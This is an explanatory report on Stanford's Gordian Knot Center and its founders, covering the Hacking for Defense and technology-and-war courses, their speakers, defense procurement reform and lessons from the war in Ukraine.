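# Steve Blank, Stanford's Gordian Knot Center and its course on technology and modern war

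## What is the Gordian Knot Center, and why was it founded?

The Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation is a teaching and policy center within Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Three people started it in November 2021: Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford; Joe Felter, a retired Army colonel who directs it; and Raj Shah, who had run the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. Its first sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps. The center's staff teach courses on technology and national security, pay students to work on defense problems, and advise officials.

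The center is named after a knot in a legend. Whoever undid it would rule Asia, and Alexander the Great cut it with his sword. The founders use the knot as a metaphor for a problem that looks impossible to solve, and they think the US has several of these at once. Most of their work responds to one they see in the military, which takes years to adopt new technology from commercial companies, now the developers of much of the technology that matters in war.

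### The founders and the startup method

Blank repaired electronic warfare equipment on aircraft for the Air Force during the Vietnam War. He then spent more than two decades in Silicon Valley and, according to Contreras in *Steve Blank Was Hacking for Defense Before It Was Cool*, founded or helped build eight startups before retiring in 1999. The Gordian Knot Center's *GKC Leadership* page describes Felter as an Army Ranger and Special Forces officer who deployed to combat in Panama, Iraq and Afghanistan, and then served from 2017 to 2019 as the Pentagon official responsible for South and Southeast Asia. He also has a Stanford doctorate. Shah had headed the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in Silicon Valley to buy from commercial technology companies.

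Blank brought a method now widely known as Lean Startup, which he developed with the entrepreneur and writer Eric Ries. Founders write down their guesses about who their customers are and what they will pay for, then test the riskiest ones cheaply before they commit to a product. The method grew out of a complaint that business schools treated a startup as a small version of a large company and taught founders to write a plan and carry it out. Unlike a large company, a startup can only guess who its customers are and what they will pay for, and a detailed plan wastes money if those guesses are wrong.

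Most of the testing uses two techniques. Customer discovery means interviewing the people who have a problem, or who control the budget for solving it, to find out whether it is the right problem to solve. A minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product that can test a guess about what those people need.

Suppose an Air Force squadron asks for software to schedule its aircrews. A conventional supplier would write a long specification and deliver a complete system some years later. A Lean Startup team would start by talking to the schedulers, the pilots and whoever pays for software. It might learn that the schedulers draw up the schedule quickly but spend most of their time redoing it when pilots' medical clearances lapse. The minimum viable product could then be a single shared page listing clearances about to expire, which a team member updates by hand. If the schedulers use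 it every morning, the team has found something worth building. If not, it has lost a week and changes its guess (a "pivot").

### From a startup class to Hacking for Defense

Blank first taught this at Stanford in 2011, in a class named Lean LaunchPad. In *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2020 Lesson Learned Presentations*, Blank (2020) recalled that he had concluded that case studies and business plans did not prepare students for the chaos of an actual startup. The National Science Foundation adopted the class the same year to train scientists who wanted to commercialize their research, followed by the National Institutes of Health in 2014 and the National Security Agency in 2015.

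The military version came about partly by accident. A student who had served in the special forces told Blank that his method sounded identical to the work of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which Colonel Pete Newell had commanded. In *Hacking for Defense & Hacking for Diplomacy*, Blank described how the unit worked. Its people went into the field to learn what soldiers were struggling with, then got equipment to them within days or weeks. They were allowed to skip the requirements documents of a hundred pages or more that normally precede a military purchase, and could buy commercial products with a government credit card. Newell had since retired to Silicon Valley and founded a consulting firm, BMNT, with Felter. Contreras reports that when Newell and Blank met, they talked for four hours and found that the diagrams they drew of their methods matched.

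Blank announced the first class in January 2016 for that spring, and his date is more reliable than the 2015 date Contreras gives. Newell, Felter and Blank kept the structure of Lean LaunchPad but adapted it for government agencies. A military agency has no revenue, so the three replaced the revenue box on the standard one-page business planning chart with a measure of mission success. They also changed "customers" to "beneficiaries". Students worked in teams of four on a real problem from a military or intelligence agency, with one mentor from that agency and another from the local community. Each week they interviewed the people who would use a solution, the people who would buy it, and the people who write its requirements.

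The new course differed mainly in its order of work from defense purchasing, which normally starts from a requirements document. *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford* (Blank, 2016) described a course in which the team and its sponsor would find out what the problem in the field was before writing requirements.

Blank, Newell and Felter involved students because they had noticed that students at research universities had little connection to the problems their government was trying to solve. Felter attributed this to a change in where technology is developed. In PolicyEd's *Hacking for Defense* (2024), a short talk for Stanford's Hoover Institution, he argued that during the Cold War the best engineering graduates went to government-affiliated labs and large defense companies because the leading work was done there. Now consumer demand drives much of the progress in AI, satellite imagery and cyber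 technology, and startups or firms like Google pay better. Blank added that a student who wanted to serve the country might think of the Peace Corps or teaching but rarely of the Defense Department, and that there were few ways to try it out short of enlisting.

The founders cited no survey for this impression, but the first year's numbers suggest they had identified a gap. Blank remembered the Vietnam-era protests at Stanford and half expected students to stay away, yet more than 70 applied for 32 places. He needed eight problems from the Defense Department and stopped taking submissions at 24. Students who apply for an entrepreneurship class don't represent the whole campus, but among them the obstacle seems to have been too few openings more than unwillingness.

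In his 2016 announcement, Blank also made the broader argument on which the center rests. For most of the twentieth century, he wrote, the US military and intelligence agencies owned the most advanced technology or could buy it. By 2016 anyone could buy low-cost drones, encryption, GPS and 3D printers, and groups such as ISIS could combine them faster than the Pentagon could write a request for proposals. He rejected two common remedies. Established contractors would delay or kill any reform of the purchasing process, he argued, and buying some new technology from Silicon Valley would fail if the technology then spent a decade in the old process while adversaries learned to counter it. He thought the US lacked people and organizations able to adopt technology quickly and in quantity.

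This diagnosis is debatable, since trained people still have to work inside the process he had given up on. But it explains why the founders first responded to a military procurement problem with a university course. Hacking for Defense has since spread to 70 universities, according to *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2026* (Blank, 2026).

### The founding announcement

By 2021 Blank and his colleagues had added two more courses: Technology, Innovation and Modern War, taught in autumn 2020, and its broader successor, Technology, Innovation and Great Power Competition. The center brought these activities together in one organization. It opened on November 30, 2021, with an online event that was also the final session of the great power course.

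In the founding announcement, Blank wrote that the center would coordinate people and resources at Stanford, other universities and across Silicon Valley toward four aims. It would spread education in national security innovation, train national security innovators, offer policy advice, and continually produce minimum viable products that could begin to solve the hardest problems. Its motto was *penitus cogitare, cito agere* ("think deeply, act quickly"). He said Stanford's advantages included its policy scholars, its engineers, and its closeness to investors with large sums to risk.

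The founders wanted the center to work on everything that creates national power, not only weapons. They summed this up as DIME-FIL: diplomacy, information, military and economic strength, finance, intelligence and law enforcement. Projects would connect any of these to commercial technology such as AI, semiconductors, biotechnology or private space launch, so a student team might study semiconductor policy or drones.

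The fourth aim, prototypes, was the founders' most ambitious promise, but its status has been uncertain from the start. The Office of Naval Research's *ONR Sponsors New Academic Center for National Security Innovation* (2021) lists three lines of effort: education, training and policy outreach. The Gordian Knot Center now describes its own work in the same three terms. However, Felter put deploying solutions "at speed and scale" first among his goals in a 2024 talk, and students can still build prototypes as projects.

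Blank and the Navy both presented the sponsorship as a repeat of a famous investment in Stanford. In 1946 the Office of Naval Research gave grants to Fred Terman, Stanford's dean of engineering, who used them to set up an electronics research laboratory. Terman staffed it with people who had built electronic warfare systems during the Second World War, and within a few years Stanford led the field in microwave electronics. Blank called the 1946 grants the first the office made to any university, while Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, then its chief, said they were among the first. Both men credit the laboratory with a large part in the rise of Silicon Valley.

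The comparison is good publicity and has real history behind it, but the two investments are different. Terman's money paid for research on devices in a laboratory full of experienced engineers, while the new center mainly teaches. If the center succeeds, it will be through what its students go on to do, and those results will take longer to appear and be much harder to attribute to the center.

Selby's own reasons were more practical. In Federal News Network's *This Naval Research innovation initiative suddenly seems super relevant*, an interview from early 2022, he described a gap between research and purchasing. The military grades technology on a nine-step readiness scale. His office had money to bring an invention to step five or six, but the program offices that buy ships and aircraft wouldn't take the risk until it reached eight or nine. People usually call this gap the valley of death.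 Selby preferred "Moat of Despair" because valleys are natural, and program offices had created this gap to protect their budgets and schedules. He wanted ideas from people the bureaucracy had not yet shaped. One of the first projects he gave the center was a "hedge strategy" for the Navy, which would complement the big warships with large numbers of small, cheap, mostly uncrewed systems whose software can change quickly. He thought getting technology across the moat required a single official with the money and authority to do it, which a university can't supply.

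The announcement's most sweeping claim was that the US had entered a great power competition for the first time in three decades and was behind. Blank wrote that China and Russia were challenging American influence and effectively cancelling it out. He offered no measure of this, and such a general claim about American power needed far more support than he gave it. Felter was more careful in the Navy's press release, saying there was "no guarantee we'll come out ahead". The claim is easier to defend if it is about speed, since a country can lead in invention and still lose ground by developing and adopting technology too slowly. Blank reported a broad consensus that the Navy was doing this, and that without major reform the US would lose the contest with China for control of the South China Sea.

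### What the founders showed the Pentagon

On April 5, 2022, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's second-ranking official, came to Stanford to hear about the center's work. Blank and Felter had 25 students, scholars, mentors and alumni do most of the talking, for three to five minutes each. They covered six initiatives, which Blank listed afterwards:

- Hacking for Defense, with three student teams presenting.
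- Operational concepts, meaning worked-out ways of using a technology to win, as distinct from the technology itself.
- National security education, chiefly the great power course.
- The Defense Innovation Scholars, a program for students working on defense problems over several quarters. It had 25 members, and Blank planned for 50 by the end of the year.
- Policy work, including Selby's hedge strategy and a conference on emerging technology among the Quad countries (the US, Japan, India and Australia).
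- Internships and career development.

Blank told Hicks that the Pentagon knows it needs people trained in science and engineering, but lacks a sizable "innovation workforce" of people who can work out what the problem is, test solutions cheaply, learn from failure, and get a product into use. He argued that China was pulling ahead by adopting these methods, which Americans had invented, and passing the results to its army.

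Hicks was receptive and named faster adoption of innovation as one of her priorities, according to the Gordian Knot Center's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Discusses Importance of Strategic Partnerships*. "My life is a Gordian knot", she joked. But she was more optimistic than her hosts and called the American defense industry and its innovators "the envy of the world".

Blank concluded that the government's efforts were piecemeal and insufficient. By his figures, a major weapons program took between 9 and 26 years to reach troops, and he wanted 18 months or less. He also wanted new companies to get contracts above $100 million, so that investors would take the market seriously, and he dismissed anything less as "innovation theater". This was a shift from 2016, when he had written off purchasing reform because he thought incumbents would block it. He was still not optimistic.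 With a fixed budget, money for new suppliers has to come from existing ones, and he called that politically impossible for the Pentagon to solve without Congress. But the center's policy work now focused on the purchasing system.

### Staff, programs and money

The center is small. Felter directs it, and Eric Volmar, who previously worked at the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital and at the Air Force's commercial innovation unit, leads the teaching. Jack Faherty, a former congressional aide, manages the programs. Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former ambassador to Russia, is principal investigator alongside Riitta Katila of the engineering school's management department. The center's *People Landing* page also lists a senior military fellow; Jeff Decker, who manages Hacking for Defense; and Ernestine Fu Mak, an investor in national security startups who co-teaches a seminar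 on Silicon Valley and the government. Blank remains a founding member, but the page does not list Shah.

Apart from the courses, the main student program is now the National Security Innovation Scholars, which looks like a continuation of the scheme Hicks heard about. Students from any discipline compete for places each quarter and receive a stipend, a mentor and a private network of contacts. In return, each produces work such as a prototype, a simulation, a policy proposal or an operational concept. The Gordian Knot Center's *Training and Research* page lists 19 scholars. The center also supports a student network named DEFCON and publishes a directory of the Pentagon offices that buy equipment, which Blank first drafted so that companies would know whom to approach. The center's *Steve Blank* page lists an April 2026 edition of the directory.

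The Gordian Knot Center's website gives no budget or list of current funders. Its *GKC Support Page* says that the center relies on friends, foundations and corporations, but names none. The page refers in places to "the Institute", so it may be a standard appeal borrowed from the parent institute. The Office of Naval Research is the only sponsor that the founders named at the launch, and neither they nor the office gave a sum. Blank thanked the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, along with two government bodies, for supporting the Hacking for Defense course in 2020, a year before the center existed.

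The lack of a list of funders matters more here than it would for most teaching programs, because the center's founders argue publicly about which kinds of company should win defense contracts. Established contractors and the investors behind their rivals both stand to gain or lose a great deal depending on the answer, and an outsider cannot tell whether any of them help to pay for the center.

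## What do the courses teach, and who speaks in them?

Hacking for Defense gives each student team one agency's problem to solve. Early in 2020 Blank and Felter began planning a class on the broader question of how new technologies become weapons and how militaries learn to fight with them. They recruited Shah, and that autumn the three taught Technology, Innovation and Modern War over Zoom to international policy and engineering students. Blank published the syllabus in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War* in September 2020, then wrote recaps of the sessions.

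Their premise was that a new weapon wins nothing until somebody works out how to fight with it. Blank's example was the first person to throw a rock. To win with rocks, a group had to learn how many people should throw them, and when. A plan for using a weapon is called an operational concept. Doctrine is a military's broader guidance on how to fight. Blank called operational concepts the minimum viable products of a doctrine, each made for a specific enemy and environment.

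The course began with six sessions on history, strategy and purchasing, followed by eight on AI, autonomy, cyber and space. In the final weeks, six student teams wrote operational concepts for solving hypothetical military problems with new technology. The syllabus scheduled military planners, a general and a congressman to advise the teams before they presented in November.

The purchasing lecture seems to have startled the students most. One commented that the Pentagon's purchasing system "isn't broken – it's obsolete". Blank traced the system to financial managers from Ford, who brought their methods to the department in the early 1960s. At the time of the lecture, the department was running 88 major programs, and Blank thought almost all of them were designed for twentieth-century wars.

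### Five steps, from tractor to tank

The instructors' central claim was that military innovation has followed the same five steps for hundreds of years. A new technology appears, someone turns it into a weapon, militaries experiment with the weapon and with operational concepts, incumbents push back, and finally somebody uses the new concept in war. They illustrated this in the second session with the tank, and Blank's account of it fits the steps as follows:

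1. New technology: late in the nineteenth century, makers of farm equipment put treads on tractors so that they could cross mud.
2. New weapon: during the First World War the British, French and Germans saw that a vehicle with treads could defeat machine guns and cross trenches.
3. Experiments: the British attacked with tanks at Flers-Courcelette in 1916 and Cambrai in 1917. The machines broke down often, and nobody had learned how to coordinate them with other forces.
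4. Resistance: leaders and suppliers of the US Army cited these failures as a reason to keep horse cavalry.
5. First use of the new concept: over twenty years the Germans put radios in their tanks and combined them with infantry, artillery and aircraft. In May 1940 their panzer divisions came through the Ardennes, and France fell.

The last step must refer to the concept, since tanks had been in combat since 1916. Germany gained the most from tanks, although Britain had used them first. The instructors wanted students to see that a country can lead in a technology and still lose to one that learns faster how to use it.

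The tank supports that lesson well, but it is weaker evidence for a repeating cycle. The resistance in Blank's story happened in the US and the breakthrough in Germany, so it doesn't follow any single army through all five steps. The instructors also chose a weapon they already knew had succeeded. Armies have resisted plenty of weapons for good reason, and without those cases students can't learn to tell when the skeptics are right. Blank had also described an exception in the first session. China built military bases on reefs in the South China Sea using ordinary dredging ships and no new technology, gambling that the US wouldn't interfere, and he called this a disruptive operational concept. The five steps make a handy checklist, but little in this history supports his hope that people who understand the pattern can manage it and speed it up.

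Blank was more convincing on why incumbents resist. He argued that generals earn their rank by leading people and managing known processes, and that most are comfortable with the technology they learned in their twenties. Budgets, careers and contractors depend on the existing systems, so a visionary with what looks like a toy seems to threaten a well-ordered organization. Blank conceded that most visionaries are "hallucinating". Dismissing them is therefore usually right, which makes the habit hard to break.

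### The AI sessions

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, opened the part on AI. He had founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, created in 2018 to spread AI through the Defense Department. Before that he ran Project Maven, which used AI to search drone video. Most of his talk, which Blank summarized in *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Modern War at Stanford, Part 4*, was about how Maven had worked.

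Maven started because analysts were watching video in twelve-hour shifts and couldn't keep up with it. Military laboratories had good AI research but nothing ready to use, and advisers pointed out that YouTube handled enormous amounts of video every day. Shanahan's team therefore adapted commercial software that detects objects in images. It released the first updates in four to five months, and later ones sometimes came about every two weeks. In Afghanistan the software failed to recognize women in full-length burkas because the training data had none. The system improved as the team fed data from the field back into it.

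Shanahan drew the lesson that users decide when a product is good enough. This is a sound way to build a tool that helps analysts sort video, but it is much harder to defend for a weapon, because a mistake that teaches the developers something may also kill a civilian. Blank doesn't discuss this difference in his summary.

Shanahan said that having a fully AI-enabled force in twenty years wouldn't guarantee the US victory over China, but that fighting an AI-enabled force without having one would carry an unacceptably high risk of defeat. He also thought new operational concepts would come from people in the field who had tried the software, and that the Pentagon was better at writing doctrine.

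Nand Mulchandani, the AI center's chief technology officer, spoke in the next session. His office was building 32 products, from predictive maintenance to warfighter health, but he compared single products in an organization of three million people to "using a peashooter against a tank". He wanted a shared platform on which any unit could build its own software. Applying the same reasoning to weapons, he argued that each generation of aircraft carrier is a larger version of the last and therefore a larger target. Internet companies had replaced giant single machines with many replaceable ones, so their systems keep working when some machines fail, and he wanted forces built that way. Blank added that the $106 million contract for the platform went to Deloitte Consulting.

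Chris Lynch also spoke at that session. He had founded the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of software engineers, and then Rebellion Defense, a company that sold AI to the military. He told students that engineers who refuse such work lose their say in how militaries use AI, because others will build the systems and set the norms. But the course's own material describes how Google's employees forced the company to withdraw as Maven's partner, so their refusal changed what at least one company would do. Lynch could reply that Maven continued without Google.

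### The autonomy sessions

Maynard Holliday of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had advised a 2015 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts. He began with definitions, which Blank found helpful because people often confuse autonomy with remote control. An autonomous system selects among courses of action by itself, using information about its surroundings and its own state. Most military drones in 2020 weren't autonomous, because a person was flying them. The board called software that plans or advises "autonomy at rest", and vehicles, robots and missiles "autonomy in motion".

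Holliday said that autonomy becomes more valuable as decisions get faster and more complex, the volume of data grows, and the setting gets more dangerous for people. Examples include a cyber attack at machine speed and a battle near Taiwan in which the enemy has jammed GPS and radio, so nobody can steer a drone remotely. The study identified trust as the main obstacle to adoption. Troops won't use a system unless they know that it will behave as intended and that a person can take control if it fails.

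The readings for this session included Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and papers on American policy and the international talks about such weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. Blank overstates this in his summary when he writes that the directive requires a human at the end of the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

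Blank ended by cautioning that fully autonomous systems for complex problems had proved much harder to build than people expected, and that the services had prototypes of autonomous vehicles but had deployed none operationally. He also worried about what would happen when the US met an enemy whose autonomous weapons followed looser rules. The students had already watched *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of tiny killer drones, which Blank called dystopian but technically possible. The talks, as he reported them, dealt mainly with whether autonomous systems would work and whether troops would use them, while the question of whether a machine should decide to kill came up mostly in the assigned material.

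Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2009 to 2012, led the tenth session. The syllabus listed its topic as military uses of autonomy, but Blank described it as being about the Defense Department and modern war. Flournoy said that in a war near China, the US would be the challenger, facing an opponent with more weapons close to home, and would need cleverer operational concepts. She wanted these concepts to compete with each other, because the usual search for consensus gave every service an equal share and produced weak ideas. She also wanted developers to build prototypes, try them in wargames, and revise both the weapon and the concept.

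Flournoy wanted many more uncrewed systems on and under the sea and in the air, working alongside people, because they add numbers cheaply and complicate an enemy's planning. She wanted a command network modeled on an electrical grid that reroutes itself when part of it fails, with humans still making the decisions. She also rejected the Cold War comparison that other speakers and the instructors relied on, since the United States and China had to cooperate on pandemics and climate change. She worried most that China's leaders would come to believe in American decline and take a risk out of false confidence.

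### The speakers

The recaps largely match the syllabus. The clearest change was in the eleventh session, when Michael Sulmeyer was scheduled to introduce cyber. In Blank's recap, Sumit Agarwal, who was scheduled for the next class, spoke in that session. The table groups the main speakers by background. An asterisk marks a name taken from the syllabus, which shows only that the person was scheduled to speak.

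| Background | 2020 | 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian officials, serving or former | Ash Carter, James Mattis, Michèle Flournoy, Will Roper, Maynard Holliday, Nand Mulchandani, Elbridge Colby* | Mattis, Holliday, Mulchandani, Mike Brown, Matt Pottinger, Anne Neuberger |
| Military officers, serving or retired | Jack Shanahan, Lorin Selby, John Raymond*, Mike Fenzel* | Shanahan, Selby, Bucky Butow, H.R. McMaster |
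| Congress | Mike Gallagher* | Gallagher |
| Companies | Christian Brose (Anduril), Chris Lynch (Rebellion Defense) | Brose, Shane Arnott (Anduril), Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), Anshu Roy (Rhombus) |
| Authors and scholars | Max Boot | Elizabeth Economy, Tai Ming Cheung, Jia Qingguo |

Carter and Mattis are former secretaries of defense, and Mattis is also a retired general. Brose was head of strategy at Anduril, which makes autonomous military systems, and wrote *The Kill Chain*, which the instructors assigned and often cited.

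This is remarkable access for a university course, but the speakers represent a narrow range of opinion. Those named publicly for 2020 include no opponents of military AI, such as the Google employees who protested against Maven, and nobody from the groups seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons. They also include nobody from the large established contractors, whom the instructors repeatedly blamed for blocking change. Anduril and Rebellion Defense, two newer companies competing with those contractors, each had a speaker.

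### Advice to the Biden administration

In January 2021 Blank set out the instructors' conclusions in *Lessons for the New Administration*, which listed five surprises. Two came from the speakers. Senior defense leaders repeatedly said that new weapons and operational concepts would not guarantee victory over a great power, and that the US could not win without allies, which meant a better-funded State Department. No speaker had stated the other three, which were that national security now depended on commercial technology but the country had no integrated strategy for it, that adversaries were exploiting the gaps between American defense, commercial and economic policy, and that the government's attempts at innovation were piecemeal.

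The instructors' main proposal was a new deputy national security adviser to coordinate innovation and industrial policy, with real influence over budgets, trade and alliances. They also wanted each key agency to have a political appointee responsible for innovation, and they wanted incentives for private companies to work on defense. Few of the Pentagon's more than 75 incubators and accelerators had led to a major program, so the instructors urged each military service to pick one or two startups and buy heavily from them.

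The instructors reported that every speaker understood the problem and wanted change. They had picked the speakers, so this agreement is weak evidence that their diagnosis was right. They also wrote that for the first time in almost a century the US was no longer guaranteed to win the next war, which is hard to reconcile with Korea or Vietnam. Their point about commercial technology is more convincing, and it shaped what they taught next.

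### From modern war to great power competition

A class about the military alone was too narrow if security also depended on trade, finance and diplomacy, so in autumn 2021 the instructors widened the course to all the elements of national power and renamed it Technology, Innovation and Great Power Competition. A team project now counted for half the grade, and Blank told students that a good library paper wouldn't be enough. They had to test their solution, which could now be a policy, using the interviews and quick tests of Hacking for Defense.

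The reading list became more balanced than the speaker list. It included an article by Michael Mazarr arguing that "great-power competition" misdescribes the present, and one by Emma Ashford calling such competition a recipe for disaster. Students had to discuss whether the label was accurate, though they heard in the lecture that the US was in such a competition and in many areas wasn't winning. Both speakers on China, Matt Pottinger and Matt Turpin, had worked on China policy at the National Security Council.

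AI and autonomy now had a week each. In *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition at Stanford, Part 3*, Blank reported figures from Mike Brown, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit. Defense's share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from 36 percent to 4 percent in fifty years, and five big technology companies outspent the main American defense contractors eleven to one. Students also read Paul Scharre's case against the idea of an AI arms race.

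For the week on autonomy, students studied the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan's drones dominated the battlefield. Seven speakers came, including Admiral Selby, members of a Navy task force on uncrewed systems, and Anduril's chief engineer. One panel discussed what ethical considerations guided the panelists' investments, whether China and Russia had similar ones, and how the differences affected America's ability to compete.

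*Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition* (Blank, 2023) describes the form the course had settled into by 2022. Four weeks covered theories of international relations and strategy toward China, and four covered semiconductors, space, cyber, AI, high-performance computing and biotechnology. Students worked on the project throughout. Between the two four-week blocks, each student wrote a 2,000-word memo on how a rival was using one technology against American interests, and Tarun Chhabra, a National Security Council official, reviewed the memos. Speakers included two senior CIA officials and the White House coordinator for semiconductor subsidies.

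Brown replaced Shah as an instructor in 2023. That year's speakers included Jia Qingguo, a Peking University professor. Blank (2024) credited him with giving students the Chinese perspective. (The post places Jia on a committee of China's "Central Committee", apparently a mistake for the national advisory body on which he served.) He is the only speaker from a rival country in the published lists, and he appeared alongside several of Washington's best-known critics of China. Student teams worked on subjects including open-source AI, aid to Ukraine and Chinese purchases of American real estate.

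Volmar joined Blank and Felter for the autumn 2024 class, when the instructors began requiring students to use AI, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI-augmented Class Tackles National Security Challenges of the Future*. For their projects, one team studied how the US could generate enough electricity for AI over the next five years, and another studied whether AI could speed up decisions across the whole government.

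### What the center teaches now

Less has been published about the great power course since then. The Gordian Knot Center's *National Security Innovation Education* page lists it under the same name, and the center names Volmar as an instructor. The last detailed account of the teaching covers autumn 2024, and the last published list of speakers is from 2023. Neither Blank nor the center appears to have released a syllabus or list of speakers for autumn 2025 or 2026.

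The center also lists a course called AI, Autonomy, and the Future of War. According to what appears to be the center's description of it, the course offers lectures and expert guests on the legal, ethical and operational questions of "creating machines with the ability to apply lethal force". That is a main subject of this course, whereas the 2020 sessions left it mostly to the readings. The description doesn't name an instructor or any guests, so it is unclear whether critics of such weapons are now among the speakers.

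Outsiders can watch one class, Silicon Valley & The U.S. Government. Ernestine Fu Mak started it in 2016 as small closed-door sessions and now leads it with Blank, Felter and Volmar. It meets weekly in autumn and spring, and recordings of recent sessions go online free every two weeks, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Science and Technology* page. Early guests included William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the founders of satellite imagery and robotics companies. More recent guests include Jeff Cole of Hidden Level, which works on radar, and Baiju Bhatt of Aetherflux, which plans to collect solar power in space.

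The most recent published guest list is for Hacking for Defense in spring 2026. The guests Blank named were Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit; Mike Brown, by then a partner at the investment firm Shield Capital; Joseph McGee, a retired general who had recently led strategy and planning for the Joint Staff; and Marise Payne, a former Australian foreign minister. Shanahan returned to open the final presentations with a talk on AI and defense. Several of the student projects that followed dealt with drones, including how to detect them without revealing one's own position and how to shoot down cheap ones without expensive missiles.

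## What do Blank and his colleagues conclude from the war in Ukraine?

Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Blank saw a satellite image of Ukraine and realized it came from Capella Space, a company that began as a student team in Hacking for Defense. In *As Silicon Valley Tries to Enlist, the Pentagon Strangles Innovation*, Blank (2022) used the image to return to his 2021 point that the United States depends on commercial technology, and argued that the way the Pentagon buys keeps out many of the companies that make it.

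### Startups at the front

Governments used to own detailed satellite pictures and classify them. By 2022 the US was buying images from startups and sharing them with Ukraine. When a Russian cyberattack hit the Viasat satellite that supplied internet service across Europe, a Ukrainian minister tweeted a request to Elon Musk, whose company shipped thousands of terminals for its Starlink satellites. Startups' drones carried supplies and looked for Russian troops. Blank wrote that all this technology cost far less than anything the big contractors sold and took a fraction of the time to develop, though he gave no prices.

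Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped set up the Defense Innovation Unit, make a more detailed case in *Ukraine and the Battlefield of the Future*, an excerpt from their 2024 book. They describe a former Uber executive who went to the front to ask Ukrainian units what they needed. He learned that artillery firing blind often takes 60 rounds to hit a target. A commercial drone improves this old weapon by showing where the shells land, so the same crew needs five rounds or fewer.

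Their evidence about the Pentagon's rules is also better than Blank's. An emergency authority allowed officials to ship equipment to Ukraine within days, but only equipment the Pentagon had already bought and stored, so its existing contracts with technology companies didn't help. Commercial satellite images became classified once they passed through military networks, and officials couldn't automatically release them to Ukraine, even when CNN was showing them. One order for backpack-sized communications units was lost until an official flew to Stuttgart and spent five hours finding it in a budget spreadsheet. Rules about aid and secrecy caused some of these delays, so faster purchasing alone wouldn't have fixed them.

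Blank's main evidence was the Defense Innovation Unit, whose budget Congress had cut by 20 percent. He blamed entrenched interests defending their share of a fixed budget. He showed that contractors had a motive, but not that they caused the cut. In *Lessons for the DoD*, a longer version on his own site, he added the simpler explanation that nobody in the unit's chain of command was willing to fight for it. He also toned down his claim that the unit had "founded or funded" most of the companies helping Ukraine, writing instead that it had found many of them.

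His proposals went well beyond the larger contracts and shorter deadlines he had urged Hicks to adopt. The Pentagon's research office would split its budget equally between traditional and commercial sources. Established contractors would mostly integrate other companies' technology, and government-funded laboratories would focus on subjects that companies neglect, such as nuclear weapons and hypersonics. New factories and shipyards would build thousands of cheap, expendable systems. Loans and tax breaks would attract private investors.

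Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, disagreed with this view of the war. Eight months into it he said that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine". He thought mass production of serious weapons mattered most, and he advised anyone who heard a good story about a startup to ask how many units it would make, at what price, and how they would work against China. Kirchhoff and Shah quote him at length and concede that he was "not altogether wrong". They report one count of 30 startup products in use at the front, but describe startups as modest players next to big contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which had booked several billion dollars in orders. They reply that both armies were combining commercial technology with traditional weapons, and that if the Pentagon saw only the traditional weapons, it would prepare for the wrong war.

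I think the narrower claim holds up but Blank's broader one doesn't. The artillery example shows that commercial drones make howitzers far more efficient, not that startups are replacing the companies that make howitzers and shells. Blank ended his longer version with the wreck of the *Moskva*, Russia's Black Sea flagship, as a warning about militaries living in the past. But Ukraine sank it with anti-ship missiles, the sort of weapon LaPlante had in mind.

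Blank later qualified his argument because of Starlink. In *Elon Musk Just Gave Europe a Reason to Replace American Technology* (2026), he wrote that Musk had restricted the military version of the service in Ukraine, apparently by personal decision, and that this had helped Russia. Blank had thought European fears of an American "kill switch" were paranoid, but he now expected allies to build their own alternatives, at great cost to American companies. In 2022 he had not raised the risk that a military that depends on a commercial supplier also depends on whoever controls that supplier.

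### The right problem before the faster purchase

In November 2025 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, began the kind of reform Blank had been demanding. In *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, Blank (2025) welcomed the reform and wrote that the old system took 8 to 16 years to turn a requirement into a delivered weapon. The department grouped its programs into portfolios. A single "portfolio acquisition executive" now oversees the requirements, contracts and testing for a family of weapons, where separate offices used to handle each step.

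Two months later, Blank (2026) warned in *Making the wrong things go faster at the Department of War* that the new system might only deliver bad ideas sooner. He liked how the new executives hold monthly reviews, as private investors do, to decide which programs to fund and which to stop. But if reviewers start by asking whether a prototype works and whether troops want it, somebody has already decided what to build, perhaps on no better grounds than "I need drones".

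He wanted every program to start with a ten-line summary of a problem, covering the challenge, why nobody can solve it now, what a solution would take, and how the military would pay for it and get it into the field. Staff would then merge summaries that describe the same problem and check whether any describes only a symptom. This process applies customer discovery inside the Pentagon. If one base asks for jammers, another for nets and a third for more guards, the underlying problem at all three may be that nobody notices small drones until they are overhead. In that case, a better sensor would help more than anything they requested.

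Blank's students have since given him another reason to worry about building too early. Ethier (2026), in *The Man Who Disrupted Entrepreneurship Education Says AI Just Disrupted Him*, reports that every team in his startup class at Stanford this year arrived on the first day with a finished product, which Blank had never seen in 16 years of teaching. A prototype that takes so little effort to build is weak evidence that anyone needs it, and Blank now says his Lean method has to change.

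In *Solving Yesterday's Problems Will Kill You*, Blank (2026) applied the argument to drones that March. The Pentagon was spending heavily to develop and deploy defenses against them, but he thought it had no good way to learn which drone problem each unit faced or whether last month's solution still worked. He proposed a continuous cycle of six steps: detect, define, develop, deploy, assess and distribute. Small teams would live with combat units and look for problems. A rough solution, about 70 percent of what the troops want, would reach them within weeks. The teams would then measure whether it still worked once the enemy had adapted, and pass the answer to other units before their next fight.

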